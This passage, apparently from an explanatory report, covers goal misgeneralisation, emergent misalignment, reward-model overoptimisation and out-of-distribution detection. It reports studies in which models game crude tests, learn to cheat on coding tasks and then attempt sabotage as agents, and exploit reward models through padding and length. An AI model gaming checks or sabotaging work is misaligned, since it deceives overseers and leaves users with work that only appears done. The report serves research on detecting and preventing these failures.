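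Shah and colleagues' definition covers the models that could still solve the problems, because they were capable of the intended task but their behaviour fitted a different one. Langosco and colleagues' definition might not cover them, because a model that follows a rule as simple as "always answer A" is better described as a device than as an agent.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave a model competing policies before reinforcement learning began. They trained a small model on 1,500 transcripts to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The questions under the two labels are identical. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled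 A, after which the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, in which training changes only the weights. They prove that the weight of any policy earning less than the maximum reward shrinks towards zero. If several policies tie for the maximum, the weight of those that began with more keeps increasing relative to the others. In this idealised setting, a model's initial tendencies therefore determine which of several equally rewarded goals it learns.

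Regular retraining may not solve the problem. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled the questions with years. A model trained on questions labelled 2025 performed poorly on those labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on the 2026 questions did not help with the 2027 ones. The researchers call these models existence proofs and do not expect natural failures to resemble them closely. Both this experiment and the always-A experiment show that a language model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but neither shows how often this happens in ordinary training.

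### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, can also change how it behaves in situations that have little to do with the new data. Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ones. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. Such models may then give malicious advice on other subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release about the team's paper in *Nature*.

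Taylor and colleagues used milder material in their dataset *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). Users set harmless tasks and mention a crude test of the result, such as its length or whether it contains certain keywords, and the assistant games the test. Models fine-tuned on these examples became more broadly misaligned. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that datasets of harmful advice, and even of unpopular aesthetic preferences, have had a similar effect.

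The training examples in these experiments contained the unwanted behaviour, so the results are not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, where a model learns a wrong goal from correct feedback. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* also lists emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as separate kinds of unintended generalisation. Researchers had not expected the unwanted behaviour to spread as far as it did.

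A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to how companies train their models. As the blogger thezvi describes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned more broadly, even attempting sabotage when used as a coding agent. Here too the original problem was reward misspecification, because the environments rewarded cheating.

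The next result looks more like goal misgeneralisation, because good behaviour rewarded in one kind of situation did not carry over to another. After the researchers gave the model safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with software tools. More varied safety training worked, just as more varied coin positions did in CoinRun. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it still learned to cheat. This last result suggests that the spread of misalignment depended on what cheating implied in its context as well as on the cheating itself.

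Learning to cheat does not always have such broad effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments where they could cheat. Both learned to cheat reliably and also cheated in new environments with a different structure, but they did not become severely misaligned. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi did not. The models and training differed from Anthropic's in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

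Fine-tuning on bad examples gives mixed results as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity generally increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

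*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended on seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples appeared to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned repeatedly.

Researchers do not agree on why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned persona already present in the model, the model may respond to the intentions that the data imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would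 be afterwards. As in Brown and Young's mazes, the model's earlier learning influenced the result, but this does not settle which explanation is right.

The treatments are also imperfect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three treatments that developers use in practice. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it remained, only in certain contexts, which could include harmless prompts. A developer who did not test those contexts could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour was gone.

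## How do learned reward models fail on outputs unlike their training data?

The language models that learned to answer A went wrong even though every rewarded answer was correct. In RLHF, the reward can also be wrong, because it comes from a reward model trained on a limited set of answers. Training a policy against that model pushes the policy towards other kinds of answers, which the reward model scores less reliably.

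A reward model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has a 0.88 probability. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices people made. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt would fit the data equally well.

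The developers then train the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, usually a language model already trained on example answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement as the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that needs no further training. The starting policy generates n answers, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This also moves the output away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

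### Why optimisation produces the shift

The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/λ). An answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its score, whether or not the score is right.

Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers are bad in a particular way, and that the reward model wrongly scores them 5 points above all the others. If λ is 2, the best policy for this objective gives such answers 11% of the time. If λ is 1, it gives them 60% of the time, and if λ is 0.5, over 99% of the time. A test on the starting policy's answers would barely reveal the error, because it affects only one answer in a hundred.

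The KL penalty slows this process, but it depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not on whether the reward model is accurate on the policy's new outputs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the policy to move when they can be confident that the new answers are better. If the answers that people compared came from another model, as they generally do, the penalty also doesn't measure distance from the reward model's training data.

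Random errors in the scores are not enough to explain why more optimisation can make answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, Var(true reward)/(Var(true reward) + Var(noise)) points of true reward, which is less than one point but never negative. With equal variances, the gain is half a point.

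Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they observed to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where extra length helps.

### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality. To measure it cheaply, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its preferences supplied 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL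 divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With both methods, the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

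Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score the policy could reach at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

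The formula also suggests a reason for developers to regularly collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. If they do this k times at equal distances, α and β stay the same, and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd log k higher than it would be without retraining. Each new reward model has learned from the policy's recent answers, so these are no longer out-of-distribution for it. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. Their experiments also leave out human errors in judging answers, since the gold model's preferences are correct by definition.

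Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

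Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The theory assumes that the true rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed. The best of N such answers is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so extra data raises the limit slowly.

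Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. If the rule holds exactly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about a quarter, and the KL limit can rise by about 4.6. The experiments did not use human preferences or train policies by reinforcement learning. The theory also treats answers as unrelated, so it does not describe how a reward model extrapolates.

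### Reward models that agree only on familiar answers

Reward models can be equally accurate on familiar answers and still score unfamiliar ones differently. For each of three tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. When judging summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models matched people's choices about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings agree even less.

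In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one ordinary answer about who created Superman. Some of this spread may be harmless, because under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts.

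Many reward models for multi-step reasoning, such as solving mathematical problems, also do worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). This is especially common in models that output only a score, without first writing a critique. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that accuracy on standard tests may not predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

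One remedy is to search for the reward model's errors and train on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model itself for the search. A language model trained to give good answers generates one word or word fragment at a time, choosing among likely continuations those that the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers with high scores in the same way. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fitted best, then retrained the reward model with the mistakes corrected.

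The new reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones when tested on answers with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelled harmful words, and they remained about as accurate on unaltered answers. The method resembles varying the coin's position in CoinRun, except that the reward model helps to choose the variations. It covers only errors that the search can find, and training a policy against the corrected model may expose others.

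### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Disagreement between reward models can also serve as a warning during training. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer, and a rule combines their scores into one reward. Three common rules take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt as follows:

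| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 5.0, 1.0, 4.2, 0.5, 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The mean ranks the unfamiliar answer first because three of the models score it highly. The other two rules rank the familiar answer first. The variance is 0.005 for the familiar answer and 4.07 for the unfamiliar one, so subtracting half the variance barely changes the familiar answer's score but lowers the unfamiliar answer's by about 2 points. Subtracting any multiple of the variance above about 0.22 would put the familiar answer first.

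Taking the lowest score in an ensemble works only if the members' scores are comparable. If each member adds its own constant to its scores for every answer to a prompt, the lowest score may simply come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one principle. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a worse distribution Q. The adversary pays a cost of λ KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The policy should then maximise the reward that remains after the adversary's best choice:

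r_safe = −λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

When λ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. As λ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula gives exactly μ − s²/(2λ), so λ = 1 subtracts half the variance. Developers need not choose the multiple of the variance separately, because it follows from λ, the weight of the KL penalty in the policy's training.

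Assuming a normal distribution greatly changes the result for the unfamiliar answer. With λ = 1, the exact formula gives 1.59, while the variance formula gives 0.87. With λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives 1.15, while the variance formula, which is then the mean minus the variance, gives −1.17, well below the lowest score that any member gave. Hahami and colleagues warn of this excess caution but still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to single low scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

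Their principle does not by itself require caution. If they replace the adversary with a Bayesian average over the uncertainty, they get the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward to μ + s²/(2λ). They use the same λ for the adversary and the KL penalty for simplicity. The paper contains no experiments. The penalty helps only if the estimated variance reflects how wrong the reward model is likely to be.

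Banerjee and colleagues instead use the variance to make the KL penalty heavier for answers whose scores are uncertain, so that the best policy depends on the score divided by its variance. In a simulation with three possible answers, the worst answer had the noisiest score. A policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for one that accounted for it. The simulation assumes that the variances are known and the errors are independent.

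With real reward models, the choice of rule mattered less than the example above suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries and had a larger reward model compare them with the starting policy's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with the mean of five that had different pretraining seeds. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the minimum was worse overall.

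### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the same five reward models score a badly padded answer at 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, although it deserves a 1. The mean is 4.0, the minimum is 3.9, and the variance is only 0.005, so there is almost no penalty for disagreement. All three rules rank this answer well above the familiar one.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases where every reward model in an ensemble wrongly favoured the same change in the policy's outputs. About 8% of the answers in their data on helpful assistants contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

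Ensembles of reward models capture uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but they underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation can move the policy's answers into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement between members would then fail to detect the most unfamiliar inputs.

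Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error shared by every evaluator in an ensemble. If they all give an answer a 4, the answer may deserve a 4, or it may deserve a 1 and they have all overrated it by 3. Because the scores are identical in both cases, telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

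Afrin and Shihab measure how much partly shared errors weaken an ensemble. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, which would limit even an unlimited number of members to the equivalent of about 1.8. The ensemble may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the errors were measured against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

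Another test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The ensemble chose slightly better answers than single reward models did and overstated their quality less. None of the five other rules tested chose clearly better answers than the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed small differences.

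Shared errors can eventually undo the benefits of an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using several other language models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

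### Reward hacking as an outlier

A different approach is to change what the reward model learns from each answer. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues first presented in an earlier conference paper, compresses each answer into a list of numbers and calculates the score from those numbers alone. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − c I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers, S is their compressed representation, Y is the person's choice, and c is a weight. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The first term favours keeping information in S that predicts the choice, and the second penalises keeping anything else. This should filter out features that are irrelevant to preferences, but a feature such as length can remain in S if it predicts people's choices in the training data, even if it would not predict them elsewhere.

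Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with an ordinary reward model on four tests with unfamiliar data, using four language models. InfoRM was more accurate with all four models. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points and averaged about 2, so InfoRM's compression helped but did not solve the problem.

The 2025 version of the work uses the compressed representation to detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues represent the starting policy's answers as a cloud of points and measure how far each of the trained policy's answers lies from its centre. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the cloud being wider in some directions than in others. Assuming the cloud follows a normal distribution, they calculate the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out, and flag an answer when this probability is below 1%. The share of flagged answers, which they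 call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as reward hacking began. Developers could use such a rise as a signal to stop training.

A method called IBL uses the same distance as a penalty by subtracting a multiple of it from the InfoRM score to get the policy's reward. Unlike the KL penalty, which acts on the probability of each word or word fragment, IBL lets the policy change its wording as long as the compressed representation stays within the usual range.

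GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers. With Meta's Llama 3 8B and prompts about helpfulness, the InfoRM policy won 37.3% of comparisons against a policy trained on the mean of an ensemble, lost 21.3%, and tied the rest. On prompts that test harmlessness, InfoRM alone still allowed some reward hacking. Its policy won 25.1% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 27.3%. With IBL added, it won 42.1% against the same opponent and lost 18.8%.

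Most of the evidence that outliers are hacked answers depends on labels from GPT-4. It labelled answers using a list of known hacking patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and wordiness, so it could have missed other kinds. Low MOP values under IBL are also weak evidence that IBL prevents hacking, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP measures. A large distance shows only that an answer differs from the starting policy's, so the penalty could also discourage answers that are unusual because they are better.

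The method also depends on InfoRM's compression. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM's representation, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones; two simpler distance measures did not.

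## How do methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work?

Two general ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs are to measure distance, as Miao and colleagues did to find hacked answers, and to measure disagreement between reward models in an ensemble. Most OOD detectors are post-hoc, meaning developers attach them to a finished network without retraining it. They differ mainly in what their scores measure.

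### Scores from the network's output

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

Output-based methods use these numbers to measure how strongly the network favours an answer. There are four common scores:

- Maximum softmax probability: max p_i. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
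- Entropy: −Σ p_i log p_i. A high value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Maximum logit: max f_i. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.
- Energy: E = −log Σ e^(f_i). A high value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives these logits for three inputs:

| Input | Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 4 | −4.07 |
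| B | 1.2, 1, 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.09 | 1.2 | −2.14 |
| C | 2, −1, −2 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 2 | −2.07 |

B looks less familiar than A on all four scores. The scores give different results for C, whose logits are each 2 lower than A's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so C has the same maximum probability and entropy as A. C looks much less familiar than A on the maximum logit and the energy, and slightly less familiar than B on the energy.

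Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability as their baseline score, but warned against reading it as the network's real confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its maximum probability averaged 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher for real digits. They also tried a score closely related to entropy, which gave largely the same results.

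When a classifier has many classes, a familiar input can have a low maximum probability because several classes are similar. If the classifier gives two related breeds a logit of 10 each for a photograph of a dog, neither breed can have a probability above 0.5, but the maximum logit is still high. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit outperformed earlier methods on all its large-scale tasks.

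Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the weakness of softmax with an identity:

log(max p_i) = E + max f_i

For input A, this is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel and useful information is lost. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles gave a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

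*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the average gap between the highest logit and the others, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce logits that are closer together. The gap is 0.25 for B but 3.5 for both A and C, so this score, like softmax, can't detect when all the logits fall by the same amount.

Output-based scores need almost no extra computation, since the network calculates the logits anyway. However, they measure the network's uncertainty about which known class fits the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this uncertainty from whether the input is unfamiliar.

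### Distances between features

A network's features are the numbers it computes in its inner layers. Feature-based methods usually take them from the last layer before the logits and measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record their features.
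2. Calculate the mean μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread around those means and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, calculate d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest result.

Suppose one class has two uncorrelated features, with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 9 and 0.25. The formula becomes d² = z₁²/9 + z₂²/0.25. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 6, because the first feature often varies by 3 and the second hardly ever does.

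The calculation treats the features of each class as normally distributed with the same spread, which may not be true of real features. The result also depends on the length of the feature vector, so an unfamiliar input with small feature values can lie close to the training data and escape detection. Müller and Hein correct for length in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) by dividing each feature vector by its length before measuring the distance, which improved detection across the networks and test sets they tried.

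The k-nearest-neighbours method makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It stores the training features and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest ones, usually the k-th nearest. But it can need much more storage than the Mahalanobis method. With 1,000 features, 1,000 classes and a million training inputs, the Mahalanobis method stores about two million numbers, while nearest neighbours stores a billion unless developers keep only a sample of the training inputs.

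*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise, which is to divide the training inputs into clusters and store only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. In its simplest version, the score is the number of a new input's features that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster for the class the network predicts.

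Ruff and colleagues introduced deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) in 2018. It trains a network φ specifically for detection, by minimising the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the training data so that familiar inputs map close to a fixed centre c. The same squared distance is the score for a new input. The method needs no class labels, but it does need an extra training run. The network could also reduce the average to zero by mapping every input to c, so the design has to prevent this, for instance by leaving out the constant terms that would make it easy.

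### The probability of the input

Likelihood-based methods follow the definition of OOD most directly. Developers train a density model, which estimates the probability p(x) of any input x under the training distribution, and use −log p(x) as the score. This usually requires training a second large model, and the scores can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which density models gave unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

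A biased coin shows one way this can happen even with a perfect density model. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that result would be very unusual, because nearly all real sequences contain some tails. An input can therefore have a high probability compared with other individual inputs and still not be typical.

Language models already calculate probabilities for text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Perplexity summarises them. For an output y of L tokens and a prompt x, it is

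exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(y_l | y_1, …, y_(l−1), x))

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gives every token a probability of 1/50. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) explain in *AP-OOD* that Ren and colleagues proposed the logarithm of perplexity in 2023 as a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar prompts. It requires no extra computation when the model is generating the output anyway. A high perplexity can also mean that a familiar prompt has many good answers.

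### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble of M classifiers can separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Like reward models trained with different random seeds, its members should agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If H is the entropy, p_m is the prediction of classifier m and p̄ is the average prediction, a standard measure of disagreement is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

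Suppose two classifiers each give two classes a probability of 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each separate prediction, so the disagreement is zero. Both predictions reflect an ambiguous input. Now suppose one classifier gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average is still 0.5 for each class, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the disagreement is about 0.64.

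An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. It also misses any error that all its members share, as happened with the reward models that all favoured lists.

### Training with examples of outliers

The network itself can learn to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs if developers have examples of some. Outlier exposure adds a large and varied collection of outliers to the training data and trains the classifier to give all K classes the same probability for each of them. The training loss is

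−log p_y(x_in) + λ × (−(1/K) Σ log p_k(x_out))

The first term trains the network to give a familiar input its correct class y, and the second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability for an outlier. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the inputs in the earlier table were outliers, the second term would be 2.40 for A and 1.11 for B, close to the minimum of 1.10. Training would therefore change the network's answer to A but barely change its answer to B.

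Liu and colleagues instead train on the energy, with a loss that penalises familiar inputs above one limit and outliers below another:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

With limits of m_in = −4 and m_out = −2, an outlier with A's logits would get a penalty of about 4.3. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, outlier exposure evens out the probabilities, while energy training directly widens the gap between familiar inputs and outliers.

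Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that both methods greatly reduced the share of unfamiliar pictures that went undetected. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures, and tested it on pictures of textures, scenes and house numbers, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the familiar pictures. Without outlier training, a threshold on the maximum probability missed 51% of the unfamiliar pictures, and one on the energy missed 33%. Outlier exposure cut the share missed to 8.5%, and energy training cut it to 3.3%.

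These test pictures were all quite unlike CIFAR-10, which made the task easier. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary the detector learns, so that boundary may not suit the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. Suitable outliers can also be scarce. A factory can have months of recordings of its machines running normally but few of faults.

Vision-language models, which compare images with text, can use words in place of example pictures. A method called NegLabel gives the model the names of the known classes and a list of "negative" labels for other things. An image's score is its similarity to the known names as a share of its total similarity to both sets of labels. If an image has a total similarity of 6 to the known names and 2 to the negative labels, its score is 6/8, or 0.75. A lower score suggests an unfamiliar image.

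### Setting the threshold

Developers usually have plenty of in-distribution data but no representative sample of the inputs the system will receive later. They can still set a threshold by scoring in-distribution inputs that they kept out of training and choosing a value that lets a given share, typically 95%, pass without an alarm. With 1,000 such inputs, the 50 most unfamiliar would trigger an alarm. The false positive rate then stays at about 5% for as long as familiar inputs continue to resemble the held-out ones. This method doesn't measure recall, which depends on inputs that nobody has yet seen.

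As an idealised example of the trade-off, suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of distant OOD inputs have a mean of 2 and those of close ones have a mean of 1, with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged | Distant inputs caught | Close inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 9% |
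| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 26% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 76% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 roughly doubles the recall for distant inputs but produces ten times as many false alarms. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and is 0.92 for distant inputs and 0.76 for close ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can therefore miss more than a third of unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold.

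For this reason, papers often also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. Familiar inputs are the positive class here, so a missed OOD input is a false positive.

### Current results on images

Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data in some way, from far-OOD inputs, which are more distinct. The standard test for large image classifiers uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. Yahiaoui and colleagues compiled results for many methods, mostly from a public leaderboard called OpenOOD. The AUROCs below are for two networks, ResNet-50 and the newer type ViT-B/16:

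| Method | ResNet-50, distant | ResNet-50, close | ViT-B/16, distant | ViT-B/16, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Maximum logit | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

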